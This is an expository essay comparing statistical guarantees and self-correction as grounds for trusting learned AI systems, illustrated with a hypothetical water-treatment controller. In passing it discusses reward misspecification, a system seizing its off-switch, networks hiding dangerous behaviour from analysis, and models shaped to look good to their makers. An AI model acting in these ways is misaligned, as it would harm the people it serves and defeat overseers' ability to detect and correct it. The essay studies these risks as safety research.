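# Statistical guarantees and self-correction as grounds for the safety of learned AI systems

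## The two positions and the terms of the dispute

A learned AI system gets its behaviour from training on data, not from hand-written rules. Anyone who puts such a system in charge of something important needs a reason to expect acceptable behaviour in situations that the training data left out. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, have offered two kinds of reason, statistical guarantees and self-correction. A statistical guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, the system's error or loss stays below a bound, either in expectation or with at least a stated probability. Self-correction means that the system finds and repairs errors in its own beliefs, reasoning or conduct. Some researchers would trust a capable learned system only if it had a statistical guarantee. Others doubt that anyone can prove a useful guarantee for such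 a system, because every proof depends on an assumption about the world, and they rely more on the system's ability to find its own mistakes.

### A controller that has never met a spill

Suppose a learned controller at a water-treatment plant on a river sets the doses of two chemicals every ten minutes: a coagulant, which makes fine dirt clump together and sink, and chlorine, which kills microbes. It uses readings of flow, cloudiness, acidity and the chlorine left in the treated water. Its designers trained it on six years of the plant's logs, during which no solvent spilled into the river. Then a tanker overturns upstream and spills solvent. If the solvent uses up chlorine, the instrument readings will look much like those from dirty runoff after a storm. The right response to a storm is to add more chlorine, but the right response to the spill is to shut the intake and call someone.

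Either of two things would have justified trusting the controller with this. One is a proof, completed before the plant switched it on, that the harm it could do would stay under some limit, even during a spill. The other is good reason to think that the controller would detect chlorine falling in clear weather, rule out a storm as the cause, and stop assuming that the river still behaved as it did in its logs.

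In the standard vocabulary, the plant's environment is everything outside the controller that affects its readings or responds to its doses, including the river, tanks, pumps, sensors and tanker driver. The policy is the rule that determines the next dose from the readings and doses so far. The reward is the number the designers use to score the result, such as one point for every hour of safe water, minus the cost of the chemicals. If the reward depends on microbes but not on solvent, a controller can get a perfect score while poisoning the town.

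The world model is the controller's description, explicit or implicit, of how the plant behaves and responds to doses. It might include the rule "When chlorine drops after rain, two more units restore it within the hour", though in a neural network nobody may be able to find that rule. A hypothesis is one candidate description, and the hypothesis class is the set of all descriptions the learning method can arrive at. The prior is the set of weights the learner gives its hypotheses before it sees any data. Training then shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the logs well. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for the six ordinary years in the logs but different predictions about solvent, training leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged, so the prior still determines which has more weight on the day of the spill.

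### Good on average, and good in every world

The claim that a learner does well in an unknown environment could mean two quite different things, and much of the dispute is about which one to ask for.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of a policy π in an environment μ, and V\*(μ) is the highest expected total reward that any policy could achieve there. The regret of π in μ is V\*(μ) − V(π, μ), the reward that the agent loses by not knowing its environment from the start. A Bayesian property concerns the average regret over the hypothesis class, weighted by the prior, while a frequentist property concerns each environment in the class separately, so that regret is small whichever one is real.

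An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose the class contains an ordinary river, with prior weight 0.999, and a river with a solvent spill, with prior weight 0.001.

| Response when chlorine falls | Regret in the ordinary river | Regret in the river with a spill | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add chlorine | 0 | 95 | 0.095 |
| Test a sample, then act | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shut the intake | 5 | 0 | 4.995 |

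Adding chlorine is easily the best policy on average, but it is disastrous in the river with the spill. Testing a sample first incurs only a small loss in either river, so a designer who wants a guarantee for each river will choose it. The Bayesian calculation favors testing only when the prior weight of a spill exceeds 1 in 95, a little over one per cent. Whether the controller is reckless therefore depends on the prior weight given to the spill, not on Bayesian reasoning as such. Because regret is never negative, an average regret of ε limits the regret in a world of prior weight w to ε/w. For the spill, this limit is 0.095 divided by 0.001, or 95, which is too high to offer any protection.

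In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the independent researcher Vanessa Kosoy raises this difficulty for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI gives every computable description of the world a prior weight, higher for simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward under those weights. By definition, no agent does better on that average, but AIXI need not be optimal in any particular world. Kosoy wants the frequentist property as well. She argues that people observe only one universe, and that without this property it is unclear why an agent optimized for an average over many should do especially well in this one. She also argues that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets, which would be an odd accident if intelligence meant doing well on average under one lucky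 prior.

Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, gave a decent reply to this in a discussion of the agenda Kosoy published in 2018. Taylor argued that evolution selected the priors that worked from a great many, so it is no coincidence that the creatures it produced have a good one. Taylor also granted part of Kosoy's point, agreeing that we still need to explain why there is a simple prior that works well in our universe. Kosoy also worried about relying on the prior alone. If the plant's controller gives serious weight to the hypothesis that a higher coagulant dose permanently ruins the filters, it will never raise the dose, and so it will never get the evidence that the hypothesis is false.

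Both properties concern only the worlds in the class. If the controller cannot form a hypothesis in which solvent enters the river, neither a proof about every world in the class nor an average over them covers the tanker. Kosoy likewise says of her own subject that the real universe is not even a member of the ensemble over which a Bayesian agent averages.

### The case for demanding a proof

The strongest form of the demand for guarantees is that nobody should give a dangerous task to a capable learned system until someone has derived, from assumptions that people can state and examine, a limit on how badly it can do. For learning agents, this limit is usually a bound on regret, which is also a bound on harm when the reward measures what people care about.

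In 2018, Kosoy gave three reasons for the demand. First, there may be only one chance. If the first very capable system fails catastrophically, nobody will be able to study the failures and adjust the design, so experience can do little to support the assumptions behind it. Second, without an underlying theory it is very hard to know how far results from existing systems carry over to larger or different ones. Third, the stakes are so large that the design should be as reliable as its builders can make it in the time that less careful competitors leave them.

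The point about evidence is perhaps the most persuasive of the three. The plant illustrates it well, because people readily extrapolate from a record like six uneventful years. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy describes researchers who measure a trend and miss the later transition at which behaviour changes altogether. She says they look one step ahead when the cliff is three steps ahead. Empirically minded institutions share some of this concern. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes in its list of research problems that people see capability jumps and scaling laws in training but have no concise theory that predicts them.

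The one-chance argument is more awkward for Kosoy. If experience can give little support to a design before its first serious use, it can also give little support to the premises of a proof about that design. Kosoy answers that researchers should prove each mathematical assumption or back it with considerable evidence, as computer scientists have done for the leading conjectures about which problems are hard to compute. For facts about the physical world, she would draw on physics, the study of brains and evolution, and experiments with weak AI systems, with cautious margins of error. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can meet this standard for a system working in an open environment.

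By 2023 Kosoy was quite modest in describing the benefit of a proof. She writes that proving a design safe reduces the problem to becoming confident in the model's assumptions, but does not give absolute confidence. She thinks this is much better than relying on a chain of informal steps, any of which may be wrong or rest on an unstated assumption. She compares it to computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is a birthday. Somebody still has to check that the assumptions hold in the system as built.

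The same comparison shows the position's greatest attraction. A cryptographer can prove a protocol sound without listing possible attacks, because the theorem covers every attack the model allows. A similar theorem for the plant would not need a list of chemicals, but it would need a true assumption broad enough to include solvent.

### The case for relying on good reasoning

The opposing position makes two claims that are easily confused. The first is that strong guarantees may not exist for very capable learners. The second is that a system that reasons well can find and repair the faults in its world model.

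The doubt about guarantees had support before Kosoy's agenda. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) studied whether an agent meant to learn to solve arbitrary problems can be asymptotically optimal, which means, roughly, that over time it comes to do as well as the best possible policy in any environment. They defined a strong and a weak version of this standard and proved that no agent can satisfy the strong one. Some ways of discounting future reward allow an agent that satisfies the weak one, but no computer could run it. Learning by trial is also limited where some mistakes are permanent. Size is a further obstacle. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties in formalizing good reasoning, points out that an agent is part of the world it models, so its models must fit inside that world. A controller at the plant, for example, cannot hold a full description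 of the river, the town and its own hardware.

These results and arguments cover very wide classes of environment and do not rule out guarantees about narrower ones. Taylor thought that asymptotic optimality could apply to bounded optimization problems but not to steering a civilization. Dosing chlorine is a bounded optimization problem on most days, but the day of the spill is harder to classify.

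The claim about repair needs separate support. *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner*, an essay about an artificial general intelligence that can do science and engineering and is trying to learn what people value, makes a bold version of it. The essay argues that anyone who finds a way for such an agent to fail obvious should explain why it would not also be obvious to the agent, or fixable by it. One such failure is using a model outside the region where it is valid, which is the controller's problem on the day of the spill. A controller with a chemist's knowledge of chemistry could notice that the river upstream is clear, infer that something other than runoff is consuming the chlorine, and order a test. It could do this without any record of a spill in its logs, because the relevant chemistry is the same in rivers it has never seen.

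However, the argument applies only while the agent is close enough to its intended purpose that its corrections bring it closer. A controller whose only aim is a good chlorine reading, for example, may recognize the spill and still keep dosing.

Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, shares the doubt about guarantees but takes no comfort from good reasoning. Byrnes, a safety researcher who starts from the learning algorithms of the human brain, expects powerful future systems to improve their world models by planning and by thinking about their own thinking. He doubts that anyone can begin with a regret bound for such a system and infer that it won't, for example, seize control of its own off-switch. This makes him more worried, because researchers would have to rule out those failures directly before they had any hope of proving the bound. In his view, a system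 can also come to pursue the wrong goal through the same active reasoning that might repair a faulty model.

Kosoy replies in the comments under Byrnes's post that anything that deserves to be called a learning algorithm, including the deep learning methods in common use, must have an average regret that vanishes in the limit, relative to some natural prior. In the same comment she grants that researchers do not yet know how to describe the right prior for those methods, or how fast the regret shrinks. Even if she is right, the operators of a plant run by a neural network could not at present work out what the bound permits on the day of the spill. Her claim is also about an average, and the table shows that an average can be excellent even when the outcome for one river is very bad.

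### Mixed views

Almost no one in this dispute holds either position in pure form. Kosoy's 2018 agenda combines theorems with as much empirical testing as possible, as an extra layer of defence in case the analysis contains an error. It also allows heuristics that nobody can fully justify, provided that they make the system more capable and leave the assumptions of the risk analysis intact, so that if they fail the system is weak rather than dangerous. When Petillo asked her about theory and experiment, she said that "we should definitely be doing both" and that theory has fallen behind. But she rejects repair by trial and error, in which a company adjusts a system until the visible problem goes away.

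Outside this small circle, engineers who work on safety-critical control also tend to want both. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, states that today's complex models come with no safety guarantees for their predictions. The workshop's participants called for better certification methods, explicit assumptions, and controllers that can respond to events that are outside their training data and that no one specified in advance. That last request is close to a description of the tanker.

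Taylor thought research on learning theory might help people choose a good prior, but she objected to the inference that an algorithm with a guarantee over some class of favourable environments is safe to run in the actual world, which she did not expect to belong to that class. The alternative she described was an agent with a fixed prior that acts on what it already has reason to believe, though she admitted that specifying the right prior directly seems hard. She expected roughly this sort of agent to have a good chance of avoiding very bad outcomes by using its knowledge. Her argument supports a well-informed reasoner, but it does not justify letting a system rewrite its own code or goals with nobody checking the changes.

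## What a statistical guarantee says about a trained system

The simplest statistical guarantee comes from testing and needs no theory of learning. An engineer runs the finished system on n cases, drawn independently from the situations in which it will be used, and counts the failures. Suppose the system fails on each case with unknown probability p. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn), and this bound falls to 5 per cent when pn reaches ln 20, or about 3. So after n trials without a failure, the engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is no more than about 3/n. To claim a failure rate below one in a million, she needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, she needs about 4.7 million trials in total, with no other failure.

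The failure rate p is a fixed number, and only the choice of trials is random. The 95 per cent describes the test. If p were above 3/n, fewer than one such test in twenty would show no failures. The engineer assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same distribution as the cases the system handles in use, and that she can recognize a failure.

The water-treatment controller makes a decision every ten minutes, or about 316,000 in six years. If it ran for six years without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate under the rule would be about one in 105,000 decisions, or one failure every two years. Even this bound is too optimistic, because decisions ten minutes apart are not independent. A storm lasts for hours, so six years of decisions contain far less evidence than their number suggests.

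### Choosing among many candidates

The 3/n rule applies to a system that the engineer fixed before the trials began. She cannot apply it to the training data, because training selects a hypothesis because it did well on those examples. If a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, at least one will probably get all ten right, but that record is no evidence of foresight. A generalization bound corrects for the number of hypotheses that could have done well by luck.

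The simplest case has a finite hypothesis class H, with |H| members, and m examples drawn independently from one distribution. Suppose that some hypothesis in H makes no errors at all under that distribution, and that the learner returns any hypothesis that fits all m examples. Call a hypothesis bad if its true error rate is above ε. One particular bad hypothesis fits all the examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that even one of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, the learner needs

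m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With at least that many examples, the learner has at most a δ chance of returning a hypothesis with error above ε. Again, only the draw of the examples is random. Testing a finished system is the special case with a single candidate (|H| = 1), and setting δ = 0.05 then gives m ≥ 3/ε.

Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify a hypothesis, so that |H| = 2^1000, and that ε and δ are both 0.001. Then ln|H| is about 693, ln(1/δ) is about 7, and the learner needs about 700,000 examples. That is surprisingly few for a class with more members than the visible universe has atoms. The number of examples depends only on the logarithm of the class's size, so each extra bit of description requires about 693 more examples.

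The price rises steeply if no hypothesis is perfect. The learner must then estimate error rates that are not zero, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent trials strays from its mean, gives a probability of at most 2e^(−2mε²) that one hypothesis's training error differs from its true error by more than ε. Adding this up over the class gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

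For the same numbers, this comes to about 350 million examples, 500 times as many. The guarantee is also weaker, since it limits only the gap between training error and true error. If the best hypothesis in the class is wrong one time in ten, the learner can satisfy the bound and still be wrong that often.

### Paying less for likely hypotheses

A bound that counts the class charges every hypothesis the same price. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") charge less for hypotheses that the designer favoured in advance. Before seeing the data, the designer fixes a prior P over the hypotheses. After training, she describes the result as another distribution Q, for instance the trained weights of a neural network with some random noise added. The charge is KL(Q‖P), the average under Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)), which is small when training has moved Q only a little way from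 P. For errors scored between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m independent examples, every Q satisfies

error(Q) ≤ training error(Q) + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ]

where error(Q) means the average error of a hypothesis picked at random from Q. If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis h, the charge is ln(1/P(h)), and if P gave every hypothesis equal weight this is ln|H| again.

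Unlike a Bayesian agent's prior, the prior P in this theorem doesn't have to reflect anyone's beliefs. The inequality holds for any P that the designer chose without looking at the data, though a poor choice makes the bound large. The theorem doesn't need a perfect hypothesis either. It does need the examples to be independent draws from the distribution that the system will face, and most of the difficulty in applying it to the real world comes from this assumption.

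### Regret over a run of decisions

All the bounds so far concern cases that don't depend on what the system does. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its guarantee is a bound on regret. Reg_T(π, μ) is the expected regret of policy π in environment μ over T steps, where the expectation is over chance events in the environment and any randomness in the agent's choices. A regret bound for a class of environments is a function f such that Reg_T(π, μ) ≤ f(T) for every μ in the class. The bound is useful when f(T)/T goes to zero as T grows, because the average regret per step then goes to zero too. A Bayesian regret bound limits only the average of Reg_T over the environments, weighted by the prior.

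A classical result about prediction gives an explicit bound of this kind. A forecaster has N rules to choose from and sees after each step how much every rule would have lost, on a scale from 0 to 1. It picks each rule with a probability that falls exponentially with the rule's total loss so far. Over T steps, its expected total loss exceeds that of the best single rule by at most √(T ln N / 2). This holds for any sequence of losses fixed in advance, even if they don't come from a stable distribution. The bound doesn't account for the possibility that an agent's earlier actions may have made its later options worse.

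With 2^1000 rules and the plant's 316,000 decisions, the excess is at most about 10,500, or 3.3 per cent of the decisions. That would be a good record for a weather forecaster, but at the plant it allows more than ten thousand decisions at the maximum loss, and the theorem does not control when they occur. AISI's *Learning Theory* makes the same point about online training, in which developers keep updating a system on the cases it encounters. This reduces the mismatch between training and use, but the regret bound covers only the average, so single errors can still occur.

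### Networks that can memorize noise

For decades these theorems were of little use to anyone who used large neural networks. A hypothetical network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits to describe, so ln|H| is about 11 million. If its designers train it on 50,000 images, the finite-class bound limits its true error to its training error plus about 10.5. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but gives no information about the network's error.

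Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* why a better measure of the class would not fix this. They took a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and replaced the labels with random ones, so that a picture of a truck might be labelled "frog". Ordinary networks with ordinary training still reached zero training error by memorizing the labels. On new images they were wrong about 90 per cent of the time, the error rate of random guessing among ten categories.

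A bound that holds for every distribution must hold for the random labels, where the gap between training error and true error is 0.9. If the bound depends only on the class and the number of examples, it is the same for the real labels, so it must allow a gap of at least 0.9 there too. Yet the same sort of network, trained on the real labels, classified most new images correctly. Its success had to depend on something about real images and on the particular weights that training finds, which a measure of the class doesn't take into account.

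This argument does not apply to PAC-Bayes bounds, because KL(Q‖P) depends on where training ends up. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks with Many More Parameters than Training Data*, used this to obtain the first nonvacuous bounds for networks of this type. They trained a network with about 470,000 weights on 55,000 images to distinguish handwritten digits from 0 to 4 from digits from 5 to 9. They centred a prior on the network's random starting weights, then adjusted the distribution of noise around the trained weights to minimise the bound. KL(Q‖P) was about 5,100. The square-root formula above would give a bound of about 24 per cent on the error, and a tighter form of the same theorem gave them 16.1 per cent. With random labels, KL(Q‖P) rose to about 200,000 and the bound went above 1, as it should.

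The noisy network's measured error on fresh images was 3.4 per cent. For a test on 10,000 fresh images with that result, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of about 4.6 per cent on the true error, with 95 per cent confidence. This is much tighter than the generalization bound of 16.1 per cent and takes far less work to obtain. The generalization bound is scientifically useful because it helps explain why a network that could have memorized noise learned something else, but a held-out test usually gives better assurance about a finished system under unchanged conditions.

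### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. It is very large, but most of the storage in a trained network is redundant. If the designer gives each hypothesis a prior weight that halves with every bit of its shortest description in a code fixed in advance, then a network that compresses to k bits has a complexity term of roughly k ln 2 in the guarantee, however many weights it has. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how far someone can compress the model without making its predictions much worse.

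In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) computed such bounds for a model the size of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. They trained only a restricted set of changes to the starting weights and stored them at low precision, so that a short code could describe them. They also mixed the model's predictions with a uniform guess, because the loss could otherwise grow without limit when the model gave the true next token a probability near zero. The resulting bounds were better than uniform guessing, but not by a wide margin. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token, while the bound on the model's loss was above 10 bits. The bound on how often the model's top guess is wrong was above 90 per cent.

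The tokens inside a document are not independent, so earlier bounds counted each document as one example, which partly explains their weakness. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead, using inequalities for sequences in which each item may depend on the ones before it. A model of 70 billion weights, stored at two bits each, takes 140 billion bits. By rough arithmetic, the square-root term for a trillion tokens is about 0.22 of the range of the loss, or a little over 3 bits if losses run from 0 to 15. For a billion documents of a thousand tokens each, it is about 7 times the whole range, so the bound guarantees nothing. The token-level method gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, compressed to about two bits per weight.

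The gain came with a change in what the bound covers. The 2023 result limits the expected loss on a new document. The 2024 result limits the expected loss on new next tokens drawn after the contexts in the training text, averaged over those contexts. It does not cover contexts that are absent from the training text.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) extends the token-level approach with an inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies, and applies it to the open Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. When developers increase model size and training data in step, the number of parameters per token stays the same, but the loss varies less and larger models lose less performance when their weights are stored at low precision. The bound on the generalization gap therefore shrinks as the models grow.

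These numbers limit next-token loss, which measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, rather than harm. A model that perfectly predicts a poisoner's letter has a very low loss on it. Developers also train their models further on instructions and tasks, and in use a model continues text that it produced itself, so neither the final weights nor the contexts are the ones in the theorem. A designer can score harm instead by defining the loss as 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, and every bound above still applies. But she then needs a reliable way to label outputs as harmful, and the bound is still a limit on an average.

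### An acceptable response to every input

In his 2018 post *Two guarantees*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano separated two demands on a trained system. The performance guarantee requires the system to do its job well on average, so its expected loss over a distribution of inputs must be at most ε. The control guarantee requires that the system never turn its abilities against the people it works for. This must hold for every input x, not just on average, so a catastrophe score c(x, π(x)) must be zero for every x.

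If the plant's controller behaves catastrophically on a set of readings that occurs with probability q, a guarantee that the average failure rate is at most ε rules this out only when q is greater than ε. With ε = 0.001, the guarantee still allows about 53 catastrophic decisions a year. In many jobs, operators could correct each error and retrain the system, but they cannot do so if the error disables the alarm that would have alerted them to it.

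Requiring acceptable behaviour on every input, rather than good behaviour on average, may be less ambitious than it sounds. "Never work against the operators" is a much looser condition than "always choose the best dose", and a system might satisfy it with a wide margin even where it chooses doses badly. Avoiding catastrophe is harder to separate from doing the job well when the job itself is dangerous. If a hospital depends on the plant's water, either shutting the intake during a spill or leaving it open may cause deaths, so the controller can avoid catastrophe only by getting the main decision right.

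*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), a summary that Christiano accepted as a reasonable account of his views, puts worst-case guarantees first among the open problems and adds that nobody knows how to formalize performance guarantees well enough to state such a guarantee. The FAQ also describes two partial measures. The first, reliability amplification, takes several copies of a system that answers correctly, say, 80 per cent of the time and combines their answers into one that is almost always right. If the errors are independent, the probability that most of 101 copies are wrong is below one in ten million. But if the network misreads an input, all its copies will misread it, and a vote will not help. The second, security amplification, tries to shrink the set of inputs that make the combined system fail.

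The operators might also train another learned system to search for inputs on which the controller would misbehave. If this checker's guarantee is an average over many controllers, the checker may still miss a flaw in the one they are about to install. They could make that controller a large share of the cases on which they grade the checker, so that repeated misses would noticeably worsen its average. But they can count a miss as an error only if somebody else finds the flaw. A related problem arises in supervising AI systems by having them debate each other. Some of these methods come with a theorem that honesty will prevail in a fraction 1 − ε of cases, and AISI lists as an open problem whether anyone can restrict what a system is able to do in the rest.

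### Estimating rare failures from a network's structure

Estimating the probability of a disaster, even one too rare to show up in tests, is a more modest aim than proving something about every input, but it captures risks that an average hides. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, works mainly on this problem. Its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a training scheme with a model M and a detector C, which outputs 1 if the model's response is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. One process looks for a distribution D of inputs x that maximizes the expected value of C(M(x)), while another adjusts M to minimize it. The scheme needs a detector that a clever model cannot fool, which is a serious problem of its own. It also needs a way to compute that expected value when catastrophes are so rare that random inputs never produce one.

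The post gives an example of how knowing a network's structure might help. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. A catastrophe then has probability 10^−18, so it would take about 10^18 samples of the complete output to see one. But someone who knew the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the estimates.

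The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If the same unusual input triggers all three, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The Center therefore proposes supplying each estimator with an explanation of the network's structure, written in a formal language and possibly as large as the network itself. An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate the estimate, so no human would have to understand it.

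The conjecture behind this is the matching sampling principle. Sampling a network 1/ε² times gives an estimate of its average output with an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of that output. The principle is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the list of its weights, with which a "mechanistic" estimator can do at least as well in the same time. The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but such an estimator is meant to work without assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Suppose there is reason to expect an average output of 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs out of 2^n. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^n, because there is no structural reason to expect the same output on the other inputs. If the network does always output 1, the explanation has to include the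 reason.

An explanation could trivially succeed by containing the answer. To prevent this, the Alignment Research Center asks for accurate estimates across randomly chosen versions of the question, with too many answers for a short explanation to list. A practical form of the conjecture adds that an algorithm can find the explanation by tracking the network during training, using an amount of compute comparable to training itself. A real estimate of the probability of catastrophe would be well worth doubling the compute.

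The Alignment Research Center first tried the idea on actual language models. Its first empirical paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs*, estimates how often a small model picks a particular, very unlikely token as its next one, a setting the Center describes as deliberately simple. Methods that look inside the network beat naive sampling, but importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare token and then corrects for the bias this introduces, did better than extrapolating from the network's internal activity. The team then moved to theory and to simpler networks with random weights, as Jacob Hilton of the Center explained in his talk *Low probability estimation*.

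The strongest result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, with random weights and no training. Its algorithm estimates a network's average output over random inputs from a bell curve without running any inputs through the network. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the activations layer by layer, tracking their means, how they vary together, and further quantities called cumulants that measure how far they depart from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

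For networks of fixed depth and width n, Wu and colleagues proved that the algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof holds for polynomial activation functions when ε² is at most about 1/n². In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and the more common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, the algorithms outperformed sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew as the event became rarer, which is useful for safety because the failures of interest are rare.

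Wu and colleagues conjecture an error bound that weakens with depth. Relative to the variance, the error would be at most a constant times (L/n)^K for a network with L hidden layers of n units each and cumulants up to order K. With n = 256 and K = 3, the factor (L/n)^K is about one in 260,000 for four layers and one in 64 for 64 layers.

The theorem's mean squared error is an average over random choices of the weights, so the result covers typical untrained networks and allows the estimator to be badly wrong about unusual ones. Training makes a network unusual, so the estimator's assumptions about which quantities are unrelated may fail, and they may fail most where training has produced something worrying. Wu and colleagues did use their estimates for training in a simple case, where one network learned to imitate another of a different width, but the imitated network had random weights.

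The Alignment Research Center openly acknowledges that much is missing. *Competing with sampling* mentions progress on trained two-layer networks. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of the Center's researchers, speaking for himself, writes that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an estimator must use learned structure. He says continued failure on such problems would be a huge red flag. The Center has opened a public contest to improve its estimation algorithms, again on random networks.

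Cryptography gives a reason to think the remaining step could be very hard. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn anything from its code beyond its output for each input. If a network's weights could hide a dangerous behaviour in this way, no analysis of the finished weights would reveal it. In response, the Center proposes recording structure as it forms during training, which is sensible but so far only a plan. Even a successful estimator would combine many plausible assumptions and would not prove a bound.

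Any such estimate also needs a description of the inputs. The Alignment Research Center researcher would learn this description from ordinary samples, because training may have shaped a network to look good to its makers, while nothing has shaped nature to fool them. That seems right about deception, but a river's conditions can still differ from those in its logs. If the description comes from six years without a solvent spill and gives a spill zero probability, the estimated probability of disaster will leave out the risk from spills, however accurately the estimator models the controller.

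## The assumption that the world resembles what was modelled

A learning system cannot determine from data alone what to do in a situation that the data left out. A spill is one such situation if the description of the inputs gives it zero probability. Anyone who wants a guarantee for such a situation has to assume some connection between it and the situations in the data.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

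In 1996, the computer scientist David Wolpert proved a result now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose there is a finite set of situations, each with two possible answers, and every way of assigning the correct answers is a possible world. If all worlds count equally, every learning method has an average error rate of exactly one half on the situations missing from its training data.

At the water plant, suppose the water is either clear or cloudy and its chlorine is either steady or falling. In each of the four situations the right response is either to keep treating the water or to shut the intake, which makes 2^4 = 16 possible worlds. The logs record the right response in three of the situations but contain no case of clear water with falling chlorine. Two worlds fit any such log, and they differ only in the missing situation. The controller has the same log in both worlds, so it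 responds the same way in both and is wrong in one of them. The 16 worlds form eight such pairs, so every controller gets the missing situation wrong in eight of the 16 worlds. Tossing a coin does no better on average, and neither does using a larger network or a longer log of the same three situations.

The bound for a finite hypothesis class is consistent with this. A class that contains every world with N situations has 2^N members, so ln|H| is about 0.69N. For an error rate of 1 per cent, the bound therefore requires at least 69N examples. A log that long would normally cover the situations already, leaving little to predict.

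The theorem shows that a successful learner succeeds partly because it prefers hypotheses that happen to suit its world, and that it could not have got all of that preference from its data. It does not show that learning fails in the actual world, where it plainly works. Giving all worlds equal weight is itself an extreme assumption, because it makes the past irrelevant to the future. A world in which chlorine stops killing microbes next week counts as much as one in which it continues to kill them. The pairing argument also assumes that the controller must choose one of the two responses. If it can call an operator who knows the answer, it can avoid the error, though this takes the operator's time.

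### Independence, shift and realizability

Proofs about learning use different assumptions to connect what was modelled to the world, and people often confuse three of these assumptions. The first is that the training examples are independent draws from a single distribution. The second is that the situations the system encounters in use resemble those in training. The third, realizability, is that the true environment is in the hypothesis class, or has non-negligible weight in the prior. Any of them can fail while the other two hold.

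Independence fails at the plant because each storm affects many decisions. If the river's condition changes every two days, or every 288 decisions, six years contain only about 1,100 independent spells. If the controller did not fail in any of them, the 3/n rule would bound the failure rate at about one spell in 365, which is still one every two years. But a failure can now mean 288 bad doses in a row. Statisticians can often correct for this by assuming that the influence of past events fades at a known rate. A six-year log can support that assumption for storms, but it is too short to show a twenty-year drought cycle.

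Now suppose the log is large and its spells are independent, but the climate changes. In training, drought affected 1 per cent of days, and the controller chose badly on 30 per cent of those days and never on others, so its overall error rate was 0.3 per cent. If drought later affects 40 per cent of days, the error rate rises to 12 per cent, although neither the controller nor the chemistry has changed. In general, if no situation becomes more than w times as common, the error rate grows by at most a factor of w. No such w exists if a situation never occurred in training. The controller can also cause a shift itself. Its logs record what happened under the doses that human operators chose, and its own doses may take the plant into conditions the operators never allowed.

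A shift is dangerous partly because a good score in training leaves so much open. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their outputs in different ways, and can therefore behave differently elsewhere. They draw on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks, for a result about which solution a Bayesian learner prefers. After n examples, a solution with average loss ℓ and complexity λ has a cost of about

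nℓ + λ ln n

and the learner favours the solution with the lower cost. Suppose a simple solution ("when chlorine falls, add more") has a loss 0.001 higher than that of a complex one ("find out what is using up the chlorine"), but a complexity lower by 10. On these leading terms, the learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 117,000 examples. If the two fit the training distribution equally well, more data of the same kind makes matters worse, and ten times as many examples multiply the odds for the simple solution by 10^10. The correct solution was available throughout, so realizability held. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that the theory describes Bayesian learners and that ordinary network training need not find the solutions a Bayesian would favour.

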